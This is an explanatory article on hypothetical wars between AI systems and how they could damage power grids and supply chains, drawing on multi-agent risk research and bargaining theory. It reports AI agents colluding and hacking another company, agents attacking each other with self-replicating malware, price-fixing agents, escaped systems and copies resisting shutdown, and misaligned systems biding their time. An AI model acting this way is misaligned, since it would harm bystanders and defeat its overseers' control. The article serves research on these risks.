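# War between AI systems and its effects on infrastructure and supply chains

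## What a war between AI systems would be

A war between AI systems, or AI war, is a conflict in which autonomous AI systems use physical or digital force against each other to gain or keep control of resources such as machines, money, territory or the computers they run on. It remains hypothetical, although small versions have appeared in laboratory tests. People who study the risks of AI care about it largely because it could harm bystanders, since the warring systems would depend on the same electricity, networks, factories and shipping as everyone else.

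In a hypothetical case, a freight company and an insurer each leave an AI system in charge of finding computing capacity, and both systems choose the same four data centres outside a port city. Each system detects that something keeps displacing its work and takes countermeasures. One locks the other out of the software that allocates the machines, the other corrupts its rival's backups, and within an hour both are fighting over the controls for the buildings' power supply. Several hundred megawatts of demand repeatedly drop off the regional grid and return, until protective equipment disconnects the lines. By evening two million people have no power, the water pumps are running on diesel and the port's cranes have stopped. Neither company wanted this outcome, and the systems had no aims concerning the city.

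The two systems in the story are agents: AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, with tools and little supervision. The company each agent acts for is its principal, though a principal can also be a private person or a state. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses both words in much this way, and acknowledges that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. The agents are fighting over compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. An AI system consists largely of its model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can restart the system elsewhere, so losing one data centre may do an agent little lasting harm.

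The power grid is part of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure quickly endangers life or the economy, as are water, communications and payments. The port is part of many supply chains, the sequences of suppliers, plants and carriers that turn raw materials into finished goods and deliver them to customers. Fighting near one link can break a supply chain at points far away.

In a multipolar world, several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power. A singleton is a single decision-maker with no rival able to oppose it. A multipolar world can give way to a singleton if one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to defeat all rivals together. AI war can happen only while the world is multipolar, because a singleton has no rival capable of fighting it.

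### Conflict in the wider sense

Hammond and colleagues treat war as one of many kinds of conflict. They use "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier. A setting is mixed-motive when the parties' aims are neither identical nor completely opposed. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier when no party could do better without another doing worse.

In the invented case, suppose the four data centres offer 100 units of capacity and each agent wants as many as it can get. Any split of all 100 units is on the frontier, whether it is even (50, 50) or lopsided (80, 20), because one agent can gain a unit only if the other loses one. Now suppose the agents fight, the fight destroys 30 units and the winner keeps the remaining 70. With even odds, each agent can expect 35 units on average, compared with 50 from the even split. Both possible results, (70, 0) and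 (0, 70), are off the frontier. For example, both agents would do better with (75, 25) than with (70, 0). Bargaining theory covers why agents that can calculate this might still fight.

This definition of conflict does not require force. Hammond and colleagues include legal disputes, a race to the bottom on legislation and the depletion of a shared natural resource alongside warfare, though they note that other writers often use the word more narrowly. One of their examples is GovSim, a simulation in which language models fish a common lake, graze a common pasture or manage pollution. Models that exhaust the shared resource have produced conflict in this sense, even if they never attack each other. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on GovSim in 2024, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse only 54 per cent of the time.

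The definition also fits war imperfectly. If one agent seized all 100 units at once by force and broke nothing, the outcome (100, 0) would lie on the frontier and so would not count as conflict. A second gap, which matters more for infrastructure, is that the frontier reflects only the parties' own aims. If two agents divided the city's electricity between them and left the city without power, they would have made an efficient bargain, and there would be no conflict under this definition.

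Hammond and colleagues would call a bargain like that collusion. They sort the failures of groups of agents by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one of their own experiments, they trained one language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which require drivers to pull over to the opposite side. The two models had the same aim throughout, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually secret and at the expense of a third party. A commercial example is price-fixing, which Hammond and colleagues discuss in connection with the pricing algorithms that German petrol stations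 began to adopt widely in 2017.

The distinction matters in practice. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse as the systems grow more capable. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated through unintended channels and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems interact, classes this as collusion. Drawing on that year's incidents, he warns that remedies can work against each other, because training agents to defer to a group makes collusion more likely, while training them to compete may bring conflict. The attack was serious, but the agents were working together against a human organisation, so it should not count as evidence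 that agents fight each other.

### What AI war is not

The closest thing to a war between AI systems is a human war with AI weapons, in which machines carry out a dispute between states. The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War* describes a Pentagon programme, the Joint All-Domain Command-and-Control System, that would gather data from many sensors, identify targets and recommend weapons. It also describes a possible battle between this system and its Russian and Chinese counterparts. The essay's most alarming scenario is a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. The term comes from the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped to push American share prices down by about 10 per cent.

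An AI takeover usually means an AI system acting against humanity, but it can overlap with a war between AI systems. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* lists the enemies that an AI system with worldwide ambitions would face: its creators, nation states, rival teams of developers, and existing or future AI systems. Fighting other AI systems would be AI war, while fighting anyone else on the list would be part of a takeover. One could lead to the other, for instance if governments relied on their own AI systems for defence.

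War between AI systems is different from commercial rivalry, in which an agent costs its rival money by outbidding it for chips or selling the same service for less, but doesn't attack its machines. It is also different from the race between developers, in which firms and governments hurry to build more capable systems. That race may create the AI systems that would fight a war, but the developers can compete without attacking anyone.

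Much therefore depends on what "force" means. Turchin and Denkenberger borrow from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and define war by its effect on the opponent's will and existence, regardless of the hardware used or the number of casualties. On that view, deleting a rival system counts as force even if it causes no physical damage. A workable definition of force is disabling, seizing or destroying what the opponent needs to act, without its agreement.

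### Hard cases

Two agents of the same firm can meet the definition if their orders contradict each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test in which, as Anderson recounts, Claude agents with conflicting goals for the same body of code used self-replicating malware against each other. The agents chose force themselves and sought control of the code, so the fight meets the definition, even though the stakes were tiny. A shared principal would normally keep such a fight small, since one manager can end it by withdrawing an order. But the agents' goals still differed, so in Hammond and colleagues' terms this was conflict, not miscoordination.

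A conflict between the cyber agents of two hostile states is harder to classify. As long as officers choose the targets and can call the agents back, the war is between the states and the agents are their weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two military AI systems whose stable stand-off breaks down within minutes, or even milliseconds, and which attack each other with stronger and stronger cyberweapons. At that speed the AI systems decide whether to keep fighting, so "AI war" seems the right name even though the dispute began between the states. The line between a human war and an AI war is not sharp, and a real conflict would quite possibly start as the first and turn into the second.

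A price war between trading agents is not an AI war, because undercutting a competitor is not force. It need not even be a failure, since buyers gain from it. The greater worry in markets is that agents will stop competing. Infobae's *Anthropic detecta que sus agentes de IA se enfrentan entre sí* (2026) describes a pricing game from the same Anthropic research, in which agents with a private channel quickly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers restricted communication, the agents kept coordinating through a public notice board and matched each other's prices to the cent. It would be different if one trading agent disabled another's servers. Hammond and colleagues mention hacking a system to limit its resources as a form of coercion, and under the definition used here it is also force.

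The last case comes from *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, also by Turchin and Denkenberger. An AI system escapes from its owners, who use its source code to start a copy and order it to find and stop the runaway. The copy may be just as powerful, and Turchin and Denkenberger regard the hunt as a possible route to AI war. The owners would presumably call it policing, since only the copy still answers to a principal. But the hunt fits the definition regardless of who is in the right, because both systems use force to decide whether the runaway stays in control of its machines. The case also shows that a different order is enough to give two systems with the same weights incompatible aims.

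### Where the idea comes from

Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation* described a war between AI systems before any machine could fight one. Turchin and Denkenberger quote at length a passage in which a character extrapolates from the nuclear arms race. He argues that once weapons reach their limit, an army can only improve the thinking of its command staff, so each side will automate its headquarters. As in chess, a machine that calculates ten moves ahead beats one that calculates fewer, so both sides have a reason to build ever larger machines. Larger machines need more data and more control over society, including how much steel the factories make. Parliaments lose their say because stopping to debate the cost would give the enemy the lead. He pictures the Earth ending up as a chessboard for two mechanical players, with people as the pawns, and concludes that this game would be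 even more destructive than a nuclear war.

Lem predicted that an arms race between states would become an arms race between machines. Turchin and Denkenberger kept this central step, but they observed that private companies were driving the actual competition in AI and that nobody had seriously tried to run a planned economy with it.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification* (2018) says the risk of war between superintelligent AI systems is under-explored because most people in AI safety expected a "hard takeoff", in which one system improves itself so fast that it dominates the world within weeks or months, before a second can catch up. Others expected several AI systems to arise but to be so good at negotiation that they would merge into one. In both cases only one system would remain, so there would be no war. The paper argues that if self-improvement is slower than expected, or the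 leader's head start shorter, several systems will develop at the same time and will either share the world or fight until one of them, or a small group, rules it. It lists cyber war, an economic war of attrition and "hot" war as possible forms, and describes hot war as the most dangerous for people because its indirect effects could reach the whole surface of the Earth, as those of a nuclear war might. It does not estimate how likely such a war is and leaves the comparison of probabilities to future work.

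Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), found the same neglect four years later. Wu concluded, more hopefully, that several competing AI systems would be safer for humanity than one, because some of them might block another's attempt to exterminate people. The argument deserves some weight, but Wu assumes that no system can destroy or control the others, which rules out any war that one side could win. Hammond and colleagues have since given the field its common vocabulary, but their discussion of military conflict mostly concerns AI systems that advise or command human forces.

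### The argument in five premises

The case for taking a catastrophic AI war seriously is a chain of claims, which can go as follows.

1. Several AI systems of comparable power arise, and their aims are incompatible.
2. These rivals fail to reach a settlement, or fail to keep one.
3. They have the means to fight, whether through computers, through machines in the physical world or through people who act for them.
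4. The fighting damages infrastructure and supply chains, on purpose or as a side effect.
5. The damage becomes catastrophic and does not stop at the level of a bad but recoverable disruption.

How hard the final premise is to satisfy depends on how "catastrophe" is defined. Turchin and Denkenberger reserve the word for human extinction or the end of civilisation, and the blackout in the invented case falls far short of that.

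Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of five conditional probabilities. If each were 80 per cent (an illustrative figure), the conclusion would have a probability of about 33 per cent. But judging each step in isolation would be a mistake. Warring AI systems that run on the public grid would be harmed by its collapse, which would give them a reason to settle that a system with its own power supply would lack.

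The two views that kept the subject obscure reject different steps in the argument that such a war could happen. People who expect a single dominant AI deny that comparable rivals will arise, and people who expect a merger deny that rivals will fail to settle. Either objection would rule out a war if it always held. If it holds only most of the time, the outcome in the remaining cases depends on ordinary facts, such as how long a grid takes to restart and how many weeks of medicine a country keeps in stock.

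## How comparable rivals with incompatible aims could arise

The first premise is that several AI systems come to hold comparable power and that their aims conflict. Most of the dispute over comparable power is about timing. The systems don't have to start out equal, since a later system can still become a rival if it appears before the leader can stop it.

### The gap between launches

Turchin and Denkenberger roughly estimated how much time would separate the first powerful AI systems. They counted about ten main developers, around 100 groups trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people at most intellectual work, and probably thousands of individuals. They assumed that 100 teams are within two years of each other and would succeed at even intervals, so a new AGI would appear about every seven days. They doubt that a week would be long enough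 for the first system to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because a system that improves itself has to test each new version.

The gap between one team finishing and the next depends heavily on the number of teams. In their other paper, Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams finishing within one year and get a gap of about eight hours, though they concede that most of these teams are not working on AGI. If only the ten main developers count, and they finish within two years, the gap is about 73 days. Ten seems the better figure for systems that need very large amounts of compute, since few organisations can pay for it.

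The estimate also assumes that every team succeeds and that no team has a head start. If most teams would finish near the middle of the two years and only a few near the beginning, the gap between the first and second teams, which is the one that matters, would be longer than the average gap. But Turchin and Denkenberger expect that a team that learns of a rival's launch will rush to start its own system, even if it isn't ready, which would shorten the gap. They point out that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone patents within two hours of each other in 1876. One near-tie is weak evidence, however, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, despite an intense effort and good spies.

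### What a lead is worth

A seven-day lead could be trivial or decisive, depending on how fast the systems' capabilities are growing. If capability doubles every *d* days and the leader is *L* days ahead, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. With a four-month lead and a doubling time of four months, the leader is twice as capable. If capability instead doubles every two weeks, a four-month lead amounts to almost nine doublings, which makes the leader about 400 times as capable.

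| Lead | Capability doubles every four months | Capability doubles every two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days (100 teams) | 1.04 times | 1.4 times |
| 73 days (ten teams) | 1.5 times | 37 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | about 400 times |

"Capability" here stands for any quantity that grows exponentially, such as the amount of research a system can do in a day. Being twice as capable doesn't make a system twice as likely to win a war, and nobody knows what ratio of capabilities would be decisive.

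The formula assumes that both systems keep growing at the same steady rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. The leader would pull away if growth sped up as systems became more capable, and the follower would catch up if growth slowed. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects the gap to widen because he thinks further improvements will get easier, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that progress in intelligence may follow a logarithmic curve, which would shrink the gap.

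### How close the leading developers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then was a little over three months, held by OpenAI's o1. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures track models rather than companies, so some of the changes may be one company's new model overtaking its old one.

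The top two developers had nearly equal scores in mid-2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April with a score of 161.3, and 47 days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with 161.0. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The best models from Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba in the same table scored between 153 and 155.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. The real gap is probably larger. *How far behind are open models*, which also used private tests, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although its data were imperfect. Even with an eight-month lag, the leader would be only four times as capable if capability doubled every four months.

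These figures mostly cover released models, and a developer's best system may be unreleased. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release. The scores also leave out compute, money and access to machines, which an agent would need in a fight. Still, if growth continues near its present rate, several systems of comparable capability are more likely, on this evidence, than one that is far ahead.

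### The case for a single winner

People who expect one system to dominate think AI progress will speed up, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system that is good at AI research improves its own design and the improved version does the same work faster. If the doubling time for capability fell to one day, even a seven-day lead would make the leader 128 times as capable as its rival, which might well be a decisive strategic advantage.

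Wu sets out and answers several further reasons Bostrom gave for expecting this outcome. The parts of an AI system could all work towards one goal and would have no reason to leak its secrets, while large human organisations waste effort because their members pursue private interests. Rivals that did learn of a better method would still need time to switch to it. An AI system with a decisive advantage would also be more likely to use it than a human government, because doubt, limited ambitions and the difficulty of coordinating people hold governments back.

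Wu's best reply is that a follower only has to resist the leader, which usually takes less time than dominating it. The leader would also need to know that its rivals exist, and some may be developing in secret. Scientific breakthroughs take time to turn into power. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. But this example is only partly reassuring, because Bostrom claims that an AI system might press an advantage that a human government would not.

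A fast take-off (a rapid rise from one level of AI capability to a much higher one) need not have a single winner. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) distinguishes it from a "concentrated" take-off, which leaves one actor with much more powerful AI than anyone else. If several developers automated their research within the same few months, all of them could grow quickly together. Carlsmith accepts that faster growth would turn a small lead in time into a larger advantage. But he notes that self-improvement can require chips, experiments and data, and that a single chip factory costs billions of dollars.

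So the single-winner view holds only if growth becomes much faster than it is now and one developer reaches that phase well before the others. Both are conceivable, and the data on released models can't rule them out, because they come from a period when people still directed most of the research.

### Rivals without a second launch

Even a developer with an unassailable lead could create its own rival, as in the earlier example of owners sending a system after a runaway copy. Escape could also produce several opponents at once. Carlsmith points out that a system that had hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers would be hard to eradicate. If those copies lost contact with each other or received different instructions, they might not stay on the same side.

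An AI system could also create a rival by improving itself. Turchin and Denkenberger describe two ways for it to do this. It can change its own code while running, which risks a crash, or it can modify a copy and test that. The second method is safer unless the copy fails its test and the original has to switch it off. By then the copy may be more intelligent than the original, and it may resist. The original would face the same problem with its successor that people face with the original, so Turchin and Denkenberger expect it to want its own theory of AI safety.

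States are another likely source of such rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that if take-off is slow, AI systems could merge with existing governments and inherit their borders and values. They also expect projects with military backing to do well, because a system that cooperates with its owners doesn't have to spend effort hiding from them or fighting them. Espionage would help keep such systems comparable in capability. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union, and Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a later AI project could likewise gain by spying on the first project or studying its failures.

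They also think that a world with many AI systems may settle into two blocs, as smaller players join one of the two largest. Their evidence is a set of analogies, including two-party politics and the rivalry between Coca-Cola and Pepsi. They acknowledge that the Cold War fit this pattern less neatly, since China acted largely independently.

Rivals could arise most easily through ordinary commerce, without anyone losing control of an AI system. A developer can sell the same model to thousands of customers, each of whom gives it different instructions. The resulting agents have the same weights, so none is inherently more capable than the others, although one may have more compute or better access.

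### Why unrelated goals collide

Two AI systems with unrelated goals, such as proving theorems and planning freight routes, could still clash. The usual reason to expect this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for almost anything. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's later list of intermediate goals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources.

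Rivalry depends mostly on resources. A theorem prover and a freight planner both benefit from more compute, but a chip searching for proofs can't plan routes at the same time.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and adds these up. It can act in every region, but some actions require resources. The agent may be indifferent to a region, meaning that nothing that happens there affects its total. The main result is that if an agent can extract resources from such a region with no lasting loss, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, then all of its best plans include extracting them. A further theorem shows that an agent that does care about the region still extracts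 the resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

In their toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to get a unit of energy and use a unit of energy to flip a bit. As long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about.

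Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that agents will trade and cooperate only while this gains them more than taking resources by force or other means. In the freight company's dispute, an even split gave each agent 50 units, and a fight left 70 for the winner. An agent with a probability *p* of winning can therefore expect 70*p* units from fighting, which is more than 50 only if *p* is above about 71 per cent. Comparable power thus weakens the incentive to fight that incompatible aims create.

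Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits of the model. It contains a single agent that finds the best possible plan, and it can represent rivals only by assuming that the agent can somehow predict what they will do. It doesn't show when a real system, with limited time and knowledge, would start to behave like this.

Philosophers have also questioned how much the general thesis predicts. *The Veto Variable* reports Gallow's objection that if an agent's desires are chosen at random, convergence makes certain choices more likely but does not guarantee them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some support for the claim that agents will seek resources such as money, energy and compute, insofar as these help with any goal. However, only a weak version of the claim holds under the paper's more flexible definition of power.

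*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a different objection, about how much power an agent would want. Most people want some money, but very few try to take over a country to get it. An argument that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity has to show that they would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which is a much stronger claim than that they would pursue some power. The objection weakens the case for AI war less, because two agents can fight over modest gains, but it does make a fight for global control harder to predict from instrumental convergence alone.

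### The militarization drive

Turchin and Denkenberger add a "militarization drive" to the list of convergent goals.

1. An AI system has goals that cover the whole Earth, or goals without limits, or it needs to survive for a long time.
2. Other AI systems, people and states have different goals, or could acquire them, so some of them will get in its way.
3. The system therefore has a reason to seek power over its actual and possible rivals.
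4. To gain that power it needs the means to destroy an opponent or change its will without negotiating. Acquiring those means is what they call militarization.
5. Its rivals see this and arm themselves in turn, which gives the first system a reason to acquire still more weapons.

The fifth step can happen even if neither system plans to attack, since weapons also improve a system's position in negotiations. The result could be a cold war, in which the AI systems keep a truce while each prepares for the other to break it.

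AI systems with good intentions could still become armed rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two systems that both aim to help humanity but disagree about how. If their goals were close enough, they could merge, or one could switch itself off and leave the work to the other. But each would have to believe what the other claimed about its goals, and either could show the other fake source code. If either remained unconvinced, both would have a reason to arm. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to Christian countries fighting each other despite sharing a religion of love.

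They also argue that a system that started with no interest in power would have to adopt military goals for a time or lose to systems that did, much as civilians become soldiers in wartime. This process resembles natural selection, and it works only if losing is common and final. Companies with limited ambitions routinely survive alongside aggressive ones, partly because courts and police protect them, and AI systems might have similar protection.

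The third step seems the weakest. A rival gives an agent a reason to deal with it, but conquest is only one way to do so, and often the one that uses the most resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add the missing condition that force must gain the agent more than trade would. Turchin and Denkenberger's argument is stronger for young systems under time pressure, which may expect a rival to appear within days and may not be able to plan carefully. Such a system could make a serious mistake that a more capable one would avoid.

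### Disputes inherited from principals

AI systems can have incompatible aims even when each does exactly what its principal wants, because their principals' aims can conflict. If two firms want the same contract, their agents will compete for it, and if two states claim the same island, each state's AI systems will plan to hold it. The military cyber agents of hostile states are the clearest case, because the states build them to defeat each other.

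This route to conflict needs weaker assumptions than instrumental convergence, because it doesn't depend on what a superintelligent system would do or on whether random goals lead to power-seeking. Many disputes of this kind already exist, and people increasingly use agents to pursue them. But this doesn't explain why the agents would use force. Most firms don't sabotage their competitors, and an agent that shared its principal's respect for the law wouldn't either. The danger is that some agents will pursue their principals' goals without that respect for the law.

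### Bounded goals, alignment and shared values

Developers might avoid the problem by giving AI systems limited goals. An agent whose task is to deliver one shipment has little reason to control the whole planet, and Wu adds that world power may not be the best way for a system with several objectives to achieve them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss an old proposal to build agents that accept any plan that is good enough, so that they have no reason to pursue every possible gain. They aren't sure it would be safe, because such an agent could accept a plan that involves building a powerful second agent that does maximise.

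AI systems that don't aim to dominate the world still seem able to do serious damage to infrastructure, though Turchin and Denkenberger largely set them aside as probably having little effect on the world. The two agents near the port sought only four data centres, yet they blacked out a city. A limited goal caps what an agent can gain from a fight, but the damage depends on what the agent can reach and on whether its goals include sparing bystanders.

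Successful alignment, which here means that AI systems reliably do what their principals intend, would help more. An aligned system would stop when told to and avoid side effects that its principal would regret. But aligning a system with one principal does not reconcile that principal with another. If every state had a perfectly obedient AI system, the likelihood of war between those systems would depend mostly on the states' choices, at least until the fighting became too fast for people to control. Only systems that also gave weight to everyone else's interests would remove the conflict of aims, and even they might disagree about what those interests are.

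One might expect copies of the same model to get along because they share the same values. Wu relies on a similar idea when he says the parts of an AI system would never betray it. Carlsmith thinks copies of a misaligned system, one that seeks power in ways its designers didn't intend, may coordinate much better than human groups. He can even imagine systems with fairly different goals cooperating against people.

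Identical values don't always produce compatible aims. If two copies of a model each want to keep their own service running, they have the same goal in words, but each wants the chips for itself. Copies that both care about the same outcome in the world, such as the total number of theorems proved, would have much less to fight about. Which kind of goal a given model has depends on how its training and instructions combine. Finding out takes experiments, and some have already set identical copies against each other.

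Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to compete for power with people and with each other. In the multipolar version of his scenario, they compete and cooperate in complicated ways. His main concern is that humans will permanently lose control, rather than that the systems will go to war with each other, and for this concern it matters little whether one system takes over or many do. He compares our position with that of chimpanzees, who have no say in what humans do even though no single human rules them. He also stresses that AI systems could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services.

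He observes that a misaligned system might behave well for years because open defiance would be too risky, then change course once other systems had disrupted society enough to improve its odds. A fight between two AI systems could so draw in others that had shown no sign of rivalry.

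## Why rivals might fight although both would lose by it

In the freight company's dispute with the insurer, both agents could have worked out that an even split was worth more to them than a fight. Political scientists face the same puzzle about states, and many later studies build on the answer given in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). War always brings losses, so both sides would be better off reaching the same outcome without fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents a deal. It isn't enough to point out that each side could gain from fighting, or that no authority above them can forbid it.

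### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stock of compute. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and otherwise B wins it. Whoever wins, A loses *a* from the fighting and B loses *b*. On average, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers peace if its share is larger than *p* − *a*. B prefers peace if its share is larger than 1 − *p* − *b*, which means A's share must be smaller than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This is the bargaining range, and its width, *a* + *b*, is the two sides' combined loss from fighting.

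Suppose *p* is 0.6, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.15. War is then worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B, and the fighting destroys the remaining 0.25. Both sides prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 to war. If they settle on 0.60, A gets 0.10 more than it could expect from war, and B gets 0.15 more. Such a range exists even when one side is much stronger. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would start at 0.80, and B would do better to give up most of the prize than to fight for it.

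The model includes only costs that the fighters care about, measured against the value of the prize. An agent with copies of its weights elsewhere may lose little in a fight. If *a* and *b* were 0.02 and 0.03, the range would shrink to 0.58–0.63, and a small misjudgement of the odds could eliminate it. A blackout in the nearby city wouldn't count unless the agents or their principals cared about it. Fearon leaves aside wars in which the leaders enjoy the gains and other people bear the costs, although he considers them very important in practice.

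Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies the puzzle to AI systems and distinguishes two possibilities. A war that is bad for people might not be bad for the AI systems that fight it. Or it might be bad for them too, and they might fail to avoid it despite being highly capable. Fearon's theory deals with the second case. He finds three ways a deal can fail but thinks only two of them, private information and commitment problems, explain much.

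### Secrets that lose their value when told

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning, but B believes A's chance is only 0.3. B will concede at most 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. A won't take less than 0.50, so they fight.

Ignorance leads to this war only if A can't correct it by telling B how strong it is. B has no reason to believe A's claim, because a much weaker A would make the same one to get a better deal. Fearon shows in a simple model that announcements don't change the risk of war if making them involves no sacrifice or risk. A side can convince its rival by doing something a weaker side wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising its army, but this can itself cause the war.

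Proving an advantage to a rival can also destroy that advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were confident of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, its government would have accepted a compromise, but it couldn't explain its strength to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

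This problem could be especially severe for AI systems, because much of their strength in a digital fight may come from knowing about unrepaired flaws in the opponent's software. If A's 0.6 chance of winning depends on one such flaw, A can prove its strength only by identifying the flaw. B would then repair it, and A's chance would fall to the 0.3 that B had assumed. A therefore does better by keeping quiet and attacking, which is worth 0.50 to it, than by accepting the most B would offer, which is 0.45. Rapid growth adds to the uncertainty, because a test of a rival's abilities in spring is a poor guide to what it can do in autumn.

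Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight if one doesn't know how costly war would be for the other. Suppose both know that *p* is 0.6, but A knows only that B's cost lies between 0 and 0.3, with every value equally likely. If A demands 0.60, B will certainly accept. If A demands 0.70, B will accept only if war would cost it more than 0.10, which is true two times in three. Demanding 0.70 gives A about 0.63 on average, more than any other demand would, so A does best by taking a one-in-three risk of war. *War Is in the Error Term* concludes from cases like this that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

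More capable AI systems might handle private information better than governments do. A rival's refusal to back down is evidence that it is stronger than it looked, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had lowered their estimate of their own chances for this reason. An AI system might lower its estimate. That would help correct honest mistakes about strength, but it wouldn't give a rival any reason to stop bluffing.

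### Rivals that grow at different speeds

A commitment problem can cause a war even if both sides have full information. It arises when a deal would benefit both sides but one of them would have a reason to break it later. The most important example for AI systems is preventive war, in which a side that expects to become weaker attacks while it still has a good chance of winning.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 in the present and 4 in the future, because the future lasts longer, and the winner of a war fought now gets both. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will be only 0.2 later. The losses from fighting are still 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.9. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole present prize, worth 1. In the future, B will concede at most 0.2 × 4 + 0.15 = 0.95, because B would rather fight than give up more. Peace is therefore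 worth at most 1.95 to A, so A attacks.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War now | 2.90 | 1.85 |
| Peace, with the best terms for A that B would later keep | 1.95 | 3.05 |
| A binding agreement to give A 3 in total | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The agreement in the last row is better than war for both sides. It fails because B would have to leave A half of the future prize at a time when B could expect 3.05 from fighting for all of it. B may sincerely want the agreement today, but both sides know that B will later want more than half. In Fearon's own version, the stronger side dictates the future terms, so A would do even worse. He stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, and need not fear a later attack.

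Whether the two can make a deal depends on the size of the shift. If A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.45, peace could be worth up to 2.95 to A, which would leave room for a deal. The danger comes from unequal growth, because two AI systems that double their capabilities at the same rate keep the same odds, however fast they grow. Suppose B starts with 40 units of capability against A's 60 and doubles every four months, while A's capability stays the same. If the odds simply matched each side's share of the total, which is a crude assumption, A's chance would fall from 0.6 to about 0.27 in eight months. Peace would then be worth at most about 2.24 to A, well below the value of attacking now.

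The stronger B expects to become, the more reason it has to limit its own growth. It could postpone a training run or give A some of its new chips. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. But A would have to be able to check that B had stopped growing, and a training run may be easier to hide than a territorial gain. Agents that could read each other's source code might partly avoid this problem, which is one reason to hope for a peaceful settlement.

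Some concessions change the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared Stalin would use his improved position to demand more, and the Winter War followed. An agent that gives up chips today likewise has fewer with which to defend the rest tomorrow. But chips can be given up a few at a time, and Fearon found that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would abruptly change the odds of winning. Giving up a whole data centre is more likely to do that than giving up a single rack of machines.

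### The advantage of striking first

Fearon's other example of a commitment problem involves two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so. The threat of later punishment doesn't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

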